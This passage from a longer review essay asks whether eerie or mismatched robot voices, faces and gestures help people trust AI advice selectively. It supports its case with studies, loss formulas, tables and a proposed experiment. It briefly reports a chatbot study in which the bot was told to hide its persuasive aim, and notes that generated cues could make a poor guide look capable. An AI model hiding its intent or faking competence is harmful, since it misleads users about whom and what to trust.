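Suppose a child asks the robot 100 questions in each subject. If its manner never changes, she might accept 75% of its answers in both, so *h* and *f* are both 0.75. If its manner changes with the subject, she might accept 95% of the arithmetic answers and 55% of the history answers. She still accepts 150 answers in total, but *h* rises to about 0.80 and *f* falls to 0.59, so she accepts about 30 wrong answers instead of about 38. She still can't tell a right history answer from a wrong one. That would require the robot to identify its doubtful answers and change its manner from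 answer to answer.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest several ways to show users a robot's limits. The robot can use movement to show what it cannot do, perhaps by trying to lift a heavy box and stopping. Its makers can show users the situations in which it is likely to fail, or tell them that it is only partly reliable. Pagliarani and colleagues also propose guided first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it alone. Drivers of partially automated cars, by contrast, often learn what the car can't do when it fails during their first few drives.

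AI models can already generate cues to ability. In *Towards Trust Calibration in Socially Interactive Agents*, Galland, Clavel and Ochs (2026) used GPT-5.4 to script the words, tone, facial expressions and gestures of an animated guide that directs a user out of a park where some paths contain traps. They asked the model to make the guide seem low, medium or high in ability. One low-ability guide looked confused, said "Uh" and paused, while a high-ability one looked confident and nodded firmly.

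The researchers had 60 people rate videos of the guides. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, for the videos in which the guides' ability varied.

| Ability requested | Perceived ability | "I would follow the virtual character's advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.71 | 0.77 |

People noticed low ability but did not distinguish between medium and high. Designers can therefore use the method to warn users about a weak system, but not yet to show them whether a stronger one has medium or high ability. The low-ability guides also seemed less benevolent, so a robot that honestly shows doubt might seem less caring.

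The generated behaviour also reproduced gender stereotypes. Galland and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the model's male characters from its female ones, then applied it to characters whose gender they had not specified. The classifier labelled 30% of the behaviours female, and most of these came from low-ability guides. A robot that used these behaviours to express uncertainty could reinforce the idea that women are less competent.

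When the researchers gave no instructions about ability, another classifier labelled 96% of the model's behaviours as high-ability. A developer who lets such a model animate a character is likely to get a confident one, whether or not its advice is good. Participants did not have to choose a path, and their ratings did not depend on whether a guide was right. The study shows that these cues affect how willing people say they are to follow advice. It does not show that the cues help people follow the right advice, and a company could use the same method to make a poor guide look capable.

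A numerical success rate is harder to misread than a nod, but it also has limits. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) examined what helps people predict whether a robot run by a general-purpose AI model will complete a task. Only an estimated success rate for that task significantly improved their predictions, and they were still right just 61.9% of the time. Part of the problem is that a success rate does not identify which attempts will fail. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time, someone who knows only that rate does best by always predicting success, which is right 70% of the time.

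Cues that change from answer to answer could do better, but they depend on how accurately the machine estimates its own ability. If the homework robot assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, its confident tone may mislead a child more than a constant tone would, because she has learned to rely on changes in its tone. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore say that designers must calibrate the cues. They want researchers to ask users to estimate, for example, how often a robot succeeds or how far it can sense, and to compare these estimates with measured values. They also want researchers to report overestimates and underestimates separately, along with how often people intervene or needlessly avoid the robot.

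They recommend repeating these tests over time because both the robot and its user change. A software update may improve a robot while its owner still judges it by its first week. Its parts may also wear out while the owner grows more confident with each day that passes without a problem.

Tying cues to competence can also make a machine harder to recognise as a machine. Listeners to the simulated scam calls took stumbles and hesitations as signs of a real person, and interjections and filler words made the Chinese truck drivers more responsive to a chatbot. A robot that says "uh" when its confidence is low may therefore seem more human and get more cooperation when users should be more cautious. A coloured light or a spoken percentage would avoid this, but users would have to learn what the light meant. Pagliarani and colleagues propose standard signals for ability and limitation, similar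 to traffic signals, so that people who learn them on one robot can understand them on another.

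## Do mismatched cues remind people that they face a machine?

A mismatch could keep people careful by reminding them what they are dealing with. Suppose the homework robot speaks in a human voice from a head with no mouth. For this to protect a child from its wrong answers, four things have to happen:

1. She notices that the voice and the head do not go together.
2. She takes this as a sign that she is dealing with a machine.
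3. This makes her think of the machine's limits, such as its weakness in history.
4. She relies on it differently, for example by checking its history answers.

The claim can fail at any step, and fewer users remain after each one. In a hypothetical case where 90% of users notice the mismatch, half of those read it as a sign of a machine, 40% of those think of the machine's limits, and half of those change what they do, the mismatch protects only 9% of users. Showing that people notice the mismatch is therefore not enough to show that it protects them.

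The fourth step can also happen without the second and third, if people take less advice from a robot just because it makes them uneasy.

### What people already know

People do notice large mismatches, at least when asked. Gong and Nass had students rate, on a ten-point scale, how consistent and well matched the talking heads' faces and voices were. The fully human agent averaged 7.4 and the fully synthetic one 7.0. The human face with a synthetic voice averaged only 2.7. The synthetic face with a human voice, which is closer to today's robots, averaged 4.1, so it seems to have been less jarring. The students gave these ratings at the end of a questionnaire, so they may have paid less attention to the mismatch during the conversation.

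The second step is harder to support. All the students knew which faces and voices were synthetic, so they learned nothing new from the mismatch. It could still have reminded them of what they knew, but then the fully synthetic agent should have been the strongest reminder, since both its face and its voice were artificial. Students trusted that agent as much as the fully human one. They therefore probably trusted the mismatched agents less for some reason other than being reminded that the agents were machines.

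People learn most from a cue when they are unsure what they are dealing with. If a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker is a machine, then hears a sound that machines make ten times as often as people do, the chance rises to 91%. If the listener was already 99% sure, it rises only to 99.9%, which is unlikely to change anything they do. An adult looking at a mechanical robot is almost always sure already that it is a machine.

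People are less sure whether they face a machine when they can't see a body. *RealityTest* (2026) used a survey of 500 people and nearly 2,000 Reddit comments to collect situations in which people could not tell whether they were dealing with an AI. In the experiment reported in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, people who had communicated with a human through a computer tended to agree that they had chatted with a "machine-based agent". Their average agreement rating was 5.12, compared with 5.92 for people who had used a chatbot and 3.10 for those who had met a human face to face.

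People cannot reliably find out whether a speaker is an AI by asking it. *RealityTest* found that 17 text models and six speech models varied considerably in how often they disclosed that they were AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) also found differences between companies' models and between text and voice. A mark such as the ring modulator does not depend on the model's answer, so it could give an uncertain caller new information.

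Young children may also be unsure whether they face a machine, even when it is a toy. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* reports that Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews children's media, assessed AI toys in 2026 and found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people." A robotic voice might help them with the second step, but they would still need to learn what machines get wrong, which an adult could teach them more directly.

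### A robot that points the wrong way

Some mismatches may even make a machine seem more human. In *To Err is Human(-like)*, Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) asked 62 German speakers, most with hardly any experience of robots, to put away nine kitchen items with help from a Honda humanoid. The robot, which had no visible facial features, told each person where every item belonged. An experimenter in the next room triggered each instruction when the person was ready.

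Everyone heard the same words in the same neutral synthetic voice. For one group, the robot stood still. For another, it made 21 gestures that matched its words, such as pointing up when it said "put it up there". For the third, only ten of the 21 gestures matched, so the robot sometimes said "up" and pointed down. The words alone always gave the right location. The researchers told people to put an item on a side table, rather than guess, if they did not understand where it went.

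Participants then rated the robot and their own performance on five-point scales. The humanlikeness score combined ten traits, including "curious", "sociable", "impatient" and "nervous". The likability score combined "polite", "sympathetic" and "humble". The closeness and enjoyment score combined how close people felt to the robot with how pleasant and fun they found the interaction.

| Measure | No gestures | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
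|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Likability | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Closeness and enjoyment | 3.23 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Would like to live with the robot | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Own competence at the task | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.05 |
| Items in the wrong place or on the side table | 2.78% | 2.65% | 11.12% |

The robot with mismatched gestures got the highest score for humanlikeness, when it should have got the lowest if contradictory cues reminded people that they faced a machine. People were also keenest to live with this robot, even though they made about four times as many errors with it and knew they had done worse.

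The robot with mismatched gestures was rated more humanlike and likable, but its advantage was statistically significant only over the motionless robot. That comparison mixes the effect of mismatched gestures with the effect of moving at all. Comparing the two gesturing robots is a better test. The mismatched one scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on both measures, but with only about 20 people per group, chance could account for a difference of that size. The experiment gives no sign that mismatched gestures made the robot seem more like a machine, and weak evidence that they made it seem more human.

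Salem and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people make sense of unpredictable behaviour by imagining intentions behind it. Several participants told the experimenter afterwards that the robot was "cheeky" or was "trying to fool" them. They had noticed the mismatch but took it as a sign of character, so it didn't remind them that they faced a machine.

The other explanation is that mistakes seem human. People point the wrong way and lose their place in a sentence, whereas many people expect machines to be exact. The listeners who took stumbles in scam calls as signs of a real person seem to have reasoned this way. If this explanation is right, adding small faults to a robot to remind people that it is a machine may instead make it seem more human.

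The questionnaire may also have contributed, because "distractible" was one of its ten human traits, and a robot that says one thing and points to another seems distractible in the ordinary sense. Even the highest humanlikeness score was below the midpoint of the scale, and participants had no reason to think the Honda robot was a person, so the mismatch at most changed what kind of robot they thought it was.

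None of this counts strongly against robotic voices as reminders. A cue can point to a machine only if people rarely produce it themselves. People often gesture carelessly, but their voices don't sound electronically altered. A human voice from a mechanical head is harder to classify because the head clearly suggests a machine and the voice a person, and a user could attend to either.

The errors bear on the fourth step because people who were unsure could put an item on the side table. If the groups had 20, 21 and 21 people, which fits the published percentages, the group with mismatched gestures put 18 of 189 items in the wrong place and three on the table. The other groups each misplaced four items and put one on the table. The contradictions therefore misled people much more often than they made them hold back. The group with mismatched gestures still placed almost nine in ten items correctly,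 so they usually followed the robot's words, though they might have been more careful if the items had been medicines instead of eggcups.

### Labels and hidden instructions

An explicit label makes the second step easy, so it is useful for testing the others. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults exchange messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label, on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. All three groups used the same chatbot.

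People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label raising or lowering persuasion by more than 3.7 points.

People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the label remembered it. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group also remembered seeing one. But 98–99% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The label also did not make people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, so it seems to have failed at the third step. People who saw the instructions were more aware of this and argued back more in their own minds, so the instructions succeeded at that step.

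A robot's metallic voice shows people that they are talking to a machine, but not what its owner wants or which answers are likely to be wrong. Because the metallic sound is present in every word, it might be harder to ignore than a banner with the same message, but people would still have to work out for themselves what to be careful about.

The result also comes from text chats about politics, and it doesn't show that people became better judges of the chatbot's arguments. Those who saw the instructions rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale and supported stronger penalties against the campaign behind it. Some may have resisted good arguments because they resented the method.

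The Chinese freight trial, in which disclosure made truck drivers less likely to respond to a voice chatbot, seems to conflict with this. One likely reason is that some drivers did not know they were dealing with a machine until it told them. Another is that the drivers could ignore the chatbot, whereas the British participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design could not measure whether disclosure discourages people from starting a conversation with a chatbot. Disclosure may affect whether people engage with a machine more than how they weigh what it says.

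### When reminders might do harm

Some people talk to a chatbot because they want company, and reminding them that it is a machine could be harmful. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) describes a New York law that requires companion chatbots to state, at least once every three hours, that they are not human and cannot feel human emotion. California has a similar law that focuses on minors. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised such rules in a February 2026 opinion paper. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument.

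Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people who feel close to a chatbot know it isn't human but become attached anyway. Reminders might strengthen the attachment, because some people confide in a chatbot when they think a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to increase closeness. Reminders might also cause distress, because people who get comfort from a chatbot can be sad that it is not a person. The researchers fear that a reminder could make an isolated user feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

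This argument rests on chatbot research, not a trial of reminders. Its best-supported claim is that knowing a companion is artificial does not prevent attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found that this knowledge did not prevent teenagers from feeling guilt, a sense of obligation or grief. Frequent reminders might still weaken such feelings. The word "attachment" may also be too strong. A review of 12 studies, described in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment.

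The claim that people confide in a chatbot because it is a machine is less certain. Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. But they used more emotional language with D12 and did not rate either as significantly more trustworthy. The topics, such as work and personal goals, were also fairly safe, so someone with a secret they are ashamed of might still prefer a machine.

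Reminding people that they face a machine could plausibly distress them, but the size of this risk is hard to estimate. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which reports a 21-day trial, found no significant effect of using a companion chatbot on people's social health. But people with a stronger desire for social connection anthropomorphised the chatbot more. These may be the people whom reminders are most meant to help, but would also hurt most.

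Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and detected no significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. A less expressive voice might be a gentler way to discourage dependence than repeated reminders that the user faces a machine, but this result is a reason to doubt that it would make much difference. However, a neutral voice is not necessarily a robotic one.

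Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders may do less harm when the conversation is not emotionally intense. A child asking a homework robot for the date of a battle is unlikely to be upset by a reminder that it is a machine, but a widower who talks to a companion robot every evening might be.

### Whether the effect lasts

A homework robot may spend years with a family, so a mismatch that makes them careful on the first day is of limited use if they soon stop noticing it. In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), Maike Paetzel and colleagues had 49 people play a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. People's opinion of its competence settled fastest, while their sense of threat changed most over time. People continued to perceive more humanlike robots differently from less humanlike ones.

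The early judgement of competence is a problem for the reminder claim. If people decide quickly how able a robot is, a cue meant to make them doubt it has to work in the first meeting. Caution that comes from feeling threatened may be unreliable, because that feeling fluctuates. The persistent differences, however, suggest that people still respond after a few meetings to how human a robot seems. The study measured impressions, so it does not show whether participants kept the robot's artificiality in mind or checked its answers.

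Unease may be especially likely to change. In *The Influence of Robot Personality on the Development of Uncanny Feelings*, Paetzel-Prusmann, Perugia and Castellano note recent evidence that uncanny first impressions can change significantly during an interaction. If so, a mismatch that protects people only because it feels strange would protect them mostly while they are new to the robot.

A recent paper in *Science Robotics* by Katharina Kühne, Yuefang Zhou and Martin Fischer also emphasises habituation (getting used to something). Universität Potsdam's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?* (2026) summarises their view that repeated experience with a robot is the main influence on people's expectations, trust and long-term acceptance. The paper is a theoretical analysis, so it gives a reason to expect the effects of a voice or face to change with time but doesn't measure how fast they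 change.

People who get used to a robot's mismatched cues don't necessarily become careless. After a month with the homework robot, a family may no longer notice its missing mouth but may have caught it getting several dates wrong. Those errors are much better evidence than the missing mouth of how reliable its history answers are. The danger of carelessness is greater when mistakes are hard to spot.

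Repeating a reminder may not solve this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even disclosing a chatbot's instructions may become less effective as people get used to it. Similarly, a child could stop noticing a constant metallic voice. A signal that comes only with doubtful answers is more likely to stay noticeable, because the child does not hear it all the time.

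## Does eeriness lower trust when the machine is wrong, or across the board?

A child who finds the homework robot creepy might accept fewer of its answers. This protects her if most of the answers she rejects are wrong, so that *f* falls and *h* stays high. If she also rejects right answers, she avoids some errors but loses answers she could have used.

A head with no mouth gives her no clue about which answers are wrong, so it could make her more selective only by making her wary enough to check each one. But checking takes some knowledge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Only people who were already very confident in their own answer were more easily persuaded of right answers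 than wrong ones. The others were about as easy to persuade either way, so making them warier might lower *h* as much as *f*.

### Eeriness and trust in 53 studies

Alipour and colleagues reviewed research on whether eeriness lowers trust at all. They searched seven databases in October 2024, screened 311 records and kept 53 studies, 41 of which tested whether an agent's uncanniness affected trust or something close to it. They coded 17 of these as finding a direct effect, 10 as finding none, and 24 as finding a conditional or indirect effect. Ten studies are counted twice because they reported both a direct effect and a conditional or indirect one. A conditional effect depends on something else, such as the user's age, while an indirect effect works through something else, such as familiarity.

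| What the study measured | Studies | Tested the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 24 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Related judgements, such as competence or credibility | 11 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions, such as willingness to use or buy | 18 | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 53 | 41 | 17 | 24 | 10 |

Of the remaining 12 studies, seven did not produce an uncanny valley effect, and five were inconclusive, mostly because they measured eeriness and trust without testing whether the two were related.

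Most of the studies in the table that measured trust itself found a direct effect, but only one of the seven that measured competence, credibility and similar judgements did. People may therefore trust an eerie agent less without thinking it less able. That would suggest a general loss of trust, because the loss would not be based on the agent's performance. However, seven is a small number of studies, and they differed from the others in many ways besides what they measured.

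The evidence is also less clear than the counts make it look. Alipour and colleagues accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, and a direct effect could be just a correlation between two sets of ratings. Some of the studies they coded as indirect treated trust as a step toward another outcome, such as befriending an avatar. Of the 53 studies, 46 did not justify their sample size with a power analysis, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect an effect. The table shows how often researchers reported an effect of eeriness but not how large it was.

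Only seven of the 53 studies recorded what people did as well as what they said. Three used trust games with money, one used investment decisions, and one asked 21 people in a brain scanner whether they would rather receive a gift from a human or an artificial agent. All five relied on pictures or hypothetical scenarios. In the other two, people played a game with a live robot, but the studies measured how competent they thought it was. None of the 53 studies measured trust objectively during a live interaction. The 2026 experiment with Pepper has since measured a live robot's influence on decisions, but it varied how expressive the robot was, not how eerie.

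### Betting on a robot's face

The review describes a study by Mathur and Reichling (2016) as perhaps the strongest evidence of a direct effect. In separate experiments, people rated pictures of 80 real robots' faces for human likeness and for likability, where lower likability meant less friendly, more unpleasant and creepier. Likability dipped for faces that were almost human. People also played an investment game, deciding how much of $100 in virtual money to entrust to each robot. iCog's *Trusting the uncanny valley* calls this game a generally accepted standard for measuring trust. The amounts followed a curve similar to that for likability, and the researchers found the same pattern with faces they had composed digitally.

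Alipour and colleagues call the result convincing. The paper's own highlights, reproduced by MindBlog (2015), make the more cautious claim that the uncanny valley "may subtly alter" trusting behaviour. An earlier game by the same researchers offers similar evidence. According to Wu et al. (2016), people wagered more against mechanical robots than against humanoid ones.

In an investment game, the partner decides how much money to give back. Mathur and Reichling's players saw only a picture of each robot, never how it behaved, so they had no evidence about which robots would be generous. The experiment shows that an unpleasant face can lead people to entrust less money to a robot when they know nothing else about it, but not whether such a face helps them avoid robots that would cheat them.

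### Eerie agents that kept people's trust

Other studies separate eeriness from trust more clearly. Weisman and Peña (2021) showed participants a talking head with their own face. Seeing this double did not directly lower trust, but it made people uneasy, and those who felt more uneasy tended to trust AI-generated messages less. The researchers treated eeriness as the link between the double and the loss of trust. But they could not assign people to feel more or less uneasy, so distrusting the messages might also have led people to call the head eerier.

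Kim (2022) compared cartoonish with hyper-realistic avatars among 119 people. Participants found the hyper-realistic avatars more uncanny and freakier, but just as trustworthy and likeable, and were equally willing to befriend them. This suggests that eeriness need not lower trust, provided the study did vary eeriness. Alipour and colleagues describe this inconsistently. They report in their results section that Kim succeeded in making the realistic avatars eerier, but write in their list of limitations that the attempt to vary eeriness was ineffective. If it was ineffective, we would expect trust to stay the same.

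Dai and MacDorman (2021) studied advice, which is closer to the homework robot's job. They had 441 people consult a virtual doctor whose appearance ranged from a cartoon to a video of a real person. Before the consultation, people found the 3D-animated versions eerier than the cartoon or the real doctor. Afterwards, eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the doctor seemed or on whether people intended to follow its advice. A friendly bedside manner made people more inclined to follow the advice. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect of the doctor's appearance, and nobody had to follow the advice in real life.

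Stein and colleagues (2020) tested mismatch more directly. They showed 134 people agents with either a humanlike body or a text interface, and described each as running on a simple algorithm or a complex AI. A humanlike body combined with a simple algorithm was notably eerier, as predicted by the view that a machine's cues should match its ability. Yet people were no less interested in using such an agent again, and they found the agents with humanlike bodies more useful than the text interfaces.

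These results suggest that eeriness matters most when people have little else to go on. In an investment game, the face is almost the only information people have, whereas in a consultation they can also judge the machine's manner and advice. But a reputation for competence does not always make up for an eerie appearance. Grazzini and colleagues (2023) found that stressing the competence of highly humanlike robots made the drawbacks of their appearance worse, because the robots then disappointed higher expectations.

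### Differences by age and setting

Older people may not find almost-human robots off-putting. In Tu and colleagues' *Age-Related Differences in the Uncanny Valley Effect* (2020), 255 people aged 18 to 87 each rated 16 robot faces from a set of 83. Liking, trust and acceptance dropped among those under 60 as the faces came close to looking fully human, but rose steadily with human likeness among those aged 60 and over. The Robot Report's *Humanoid robots don't provoke fear in older people, finds German study* (2020) describes a similar result from Jena, where older people preferred robots that looked more human.

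Tu's team wanted to know how older adults would react to assistive robots, which might help with a shortage of caregivers. Both arguments about mismatch are weaker for this group. An almost human face would not lower their trust in a good care robot, so there is less need to fix it for that reason, and it would not make them wary of a bad one. But the ratings came from pictures, and participants had to decide for themselves what "human-like" meant. The study also compared age groups at only one time, so it cannot show whether people become more tolerant with age or whether this generation differs from later ones.

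Setting also matters. Jung and colleagues (2021) showed 505 people pictures of five increasingly humanlike robots and described each as a tutor or a hotel receptionist. The almost human version made people most uneasy. Trust dipped at intermediate levels of human likeness in both jobs, but less for the tutor. Perhaps people pay more attention to ability when a job needs expertise. If so, an eerie robot tutor would lose fewer good pupils, but its eeriness would also do less to make them careful, even though they might struggle to spot its mistakes. Jung's team measured trust with a single question, so this result is only a reason to test the idea.

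Researchers have not found a simple rule for which jobs suit a humanlike robot. Lin and colleagues (2022) found that people trusted very humanlike robots less with mechanical tasks such as cleaning rooms, and generally preferred moderately humanlike ones for both mechanical and social work. Sharma and Vemuri (2022) found that people accepted more humanlike avatars in technical jobs but resisted them as judges or artists.

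### When a general fall in trust helps

Suppose eeriness does lower trust across the board. This could still protect people if wrong advice is common enough or costly enough. Let *p* be the share of a machine's advice that is right, *c* the cost of rejecting right advice, and *C* the cost of following wrong advice. The average loss per piece of advice is then

*L* = *p*(1 − *h*)*c* + (1 − *p*)*fC*

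Here *p*(1 − *h*)*c* is the loss from rejecting right advice, and (1 − *p*)*fC* is the loss from following wrong advice. If an eerie persona lowers both *h* and *f* by an amount *d*, the loss changes by

*d*[*pc* − (1 − *p*)*C*]

If eeriness lowers trust equally whether the machine is right or wrong, the user gains only if (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than *pc*, where *p* is the probability that the machine is right, *C* is the harm from following wrong advice, and *c* is the harm from rejecting right advice. This means *C*/*c* must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*). For a machine that is right 80% of the time, following wrong advice must be more than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

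The more reliable a robot is, the more harmful its wrong answers must be for a general fall in trust to help. The homework robot is right about history 55% of the time, so a general fall in trust helps if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In arithmetic, where the robot is right 95% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than 19 times as much harm. The same creepy face could therefore help a child with history and hinder them in arithmetic.

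The harm from extra distrust depends on what the user would do without the advice. If the child can look up a date in two minutes, she loses little by rejecting a right answer, but she loses more if she has no book and no adult to ask. With medicines, following wrong advice can be hundreds of times worse than spending a minute phoning a pharmacist, so a general fall in trust could help even with a very reliable machine.

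The next table compares four users of a machine that is right 80% of the time. The penalty for rejecting right advice is 1, and the penalty for following wrong advice varies by column.

| User | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Follows 60% of all advice | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Follows nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Follows 95% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

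Users who cannot tell a robot's right advice from its wrong advice do best by following all of it or none, rather than a share in between such as 60%, because their loss changes linearly with the share they follow. This weakens the case for using eeriness as a safeguard. If making the robot creepier helps these users at all by leading them to follow less of its advice, removing the robot would help them more.

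The selective user does best in every column, even though she follows 80% of the advice overall.

Eeriness might also lower both *f* and *h*, but *f* more. The user then gains if (1 − *p*)*C* times the fall in *f* exceeds *pc* times the fall in *h*. At 80% reliability and with *C* = *c*, *f* has to fall more than four times as far as *h*. A slight tendency to doubt wrong answers more than right ones would therefore not make eeriness worthwhile.

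For simplicity, the formula assumes that rejecting wrong advice does no harm and that all errors are equally harmful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general method. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the machine just as often but on the best possible occasions. Any gap between their results is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The rest of the person's loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely.

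The user who follows 60% of all advice, right or wrong, loses 0.44 when both kinds of error are weighted equally. If the questions contained enough clues to identify every error, an ideal user who followed 60% of the advice would follow only right advice and lose 0.20. So 0.24 of the real user's loss comes from choosing poorly which advice to follow, and 0.20 from following too little of it.

Real questions often contain fewer clues. Guo and colleagues object to the common practice of calling every accepted error overreliance, because someone who knows only that a machine is usually right may be sensible to follow it. A child who can't check the homework robot's arithmetic should probably accept all of it, including the occasional mistake.

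### How agreement between cues can persuade

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how *h* and *f* can rise together. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications.

Showing these separate assessments raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%. But the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, so *f* rose from about 0.56 to 0.65. By the loss formula, the change helped only if following wrong advice was less than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

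People followed the AI more when they saw the two assessments agree, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no sign of accuracy.

The system had no voice or body, so the experiment is only an analogy for a matched persona. Still, it suggests that people may take a match between a robot's voice and face as a reason to believe it, even when the match has nothing to do with whether the robot is right. It gives less support to the idea that mismatched cues make people careful.

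### Experiments that come close

*Effect of a Virtual Agent's Appearance and Voice on Uncanny Valley* (2024) reports the experiment most relevant to this question, led by Maryam Alimardani, who also co-wrote the review of 53 studies. People tried to recognise emotions while a virtual agent gave them recommendations. The agent had a human or robotic appearance and a humanlike or robotic voice, giving two matched and two mismatched versions. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and by how far people's final decisions conformed to the agent's input.

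The mismatch changed how humanlike the agent seemed but not how much people's behaviour showed trust in it. This is evidence against a large general fall in trust, at least for that agent and task. But conformity alone cannot show whether people became more selective. According to Alipour and colleagues, the experimenters thought the quality of the recommendations and the agent's perceived competence probably mattered more than its human likeness.

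*Talking body* also found that neither an agent's body nor its voice had a significant effect on trust. The study combined two bodies, a loudspeaker and a robot, with four voices that differed in how human they sounded. Both the body and the voice did affect how humanlike people found the agent. The study used questionnaires, so it also cannot show whether people could tell good advice from bad.

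*How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams* (Westby, Radke and colleagues, 2023) varied both voice and reliability. Sixty-nine people in 20 teams had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An assistant they could hear but not see gave six clues, in either an actor's voice or a robotic one. The clues were all true for half the teams and all false for the other half.

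On a trust scale from 6 to 30, true clues raised scores by 12 to 16 points depending on the voice, though the voice made no significant difference. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues were 1.4 of the puzzle's seven milestones ahead, but the gap was no longer statistically significant at the end. Several teams with false clues made fast progress once they realised the assistant was unhelpful. People seem to have quickly learned to judge the assistant by its clues when the puzzle showed them whether a clue worked.

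However, Westby and colleagues had only five teams for each version of the assistant, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the voice. The assistant also had no body for its voice to clash with. Each team heard only true clues or only false ones, so nobody had to pick out the errors of a mostly reliable adviser, as the family with the homework robot must.

Kulms and Kopp's 2019 experiment also varied the quality of advice, but it compared more and less humanlike agents, not matched and mismatched ones. No published experiment seems to have varied both mismatch and reliability and recorded *h* and *f*. Without one, we can't tell whether a mismatch makes people reject wrong advice in particular or more advice overall, right or wrong.

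### The missing experiment

The experiment would cross human and machine voices with human and machine bodies, as Gong and Nass did, but with live robots and current voices. It would need several voices and bodies of each kind, so that one odd pairing could not determine the result. The robots would all use the same wording to answer questions with known answers. Some would be right 60% of the time and others 90%, with the errors placed at random.

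Each participant should answer before hearing the robot and again afterwards, because someone who already believes that a battle took place in 1815 has not relied on a robot that gives the same date. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures that account for this, including how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the machine's right one. Researchers could compare this with how often people who start with the right answer abandon it for the machine's wrong one. These are stricter versions of *h* and *f*, because they count only advice that could have changed the person's mind.

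The researchers should tell half the participants the right answer after each question. Jones and colleagues found that people judged an AI adviser much better when they got feedback. With feedback, people followed an adviser that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the adviser that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. People also relied heavily on the adviser at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. An eerie persona might therefore matter most when users never find out who was right, and hardly at all once they have seen the machine fail a few times.

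The experiment should also measure eeriness and check that people understood every word. Otherwise, people might seem cautious about a robotic voice when they simply couldn't understand it. Including people over 60 would test whether the absence of a dip in Tu's ratings extends to advice. Repeating the sessions over several weeks would show whether any effect lasts after the robot's novelty wears off.

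Here is how the results might look for a robot that is right 80% of the time. The numbers are invented, and both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1.

| Persona and result | *h* | *f* | Share of all advice followed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.80 | 0.60 | 76% | 0.28 |
| Mismatched, with a general fall in trust | 0.70 | 0.50 | 66% | 0.34 |
| Mismatched, with more selective reliance | 0.78 | 0.35 | 69% | 0.25 |

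People follow less advice in both mismatched cases than they do with the matched robot, but they end up worse off in one case and better off in the other.

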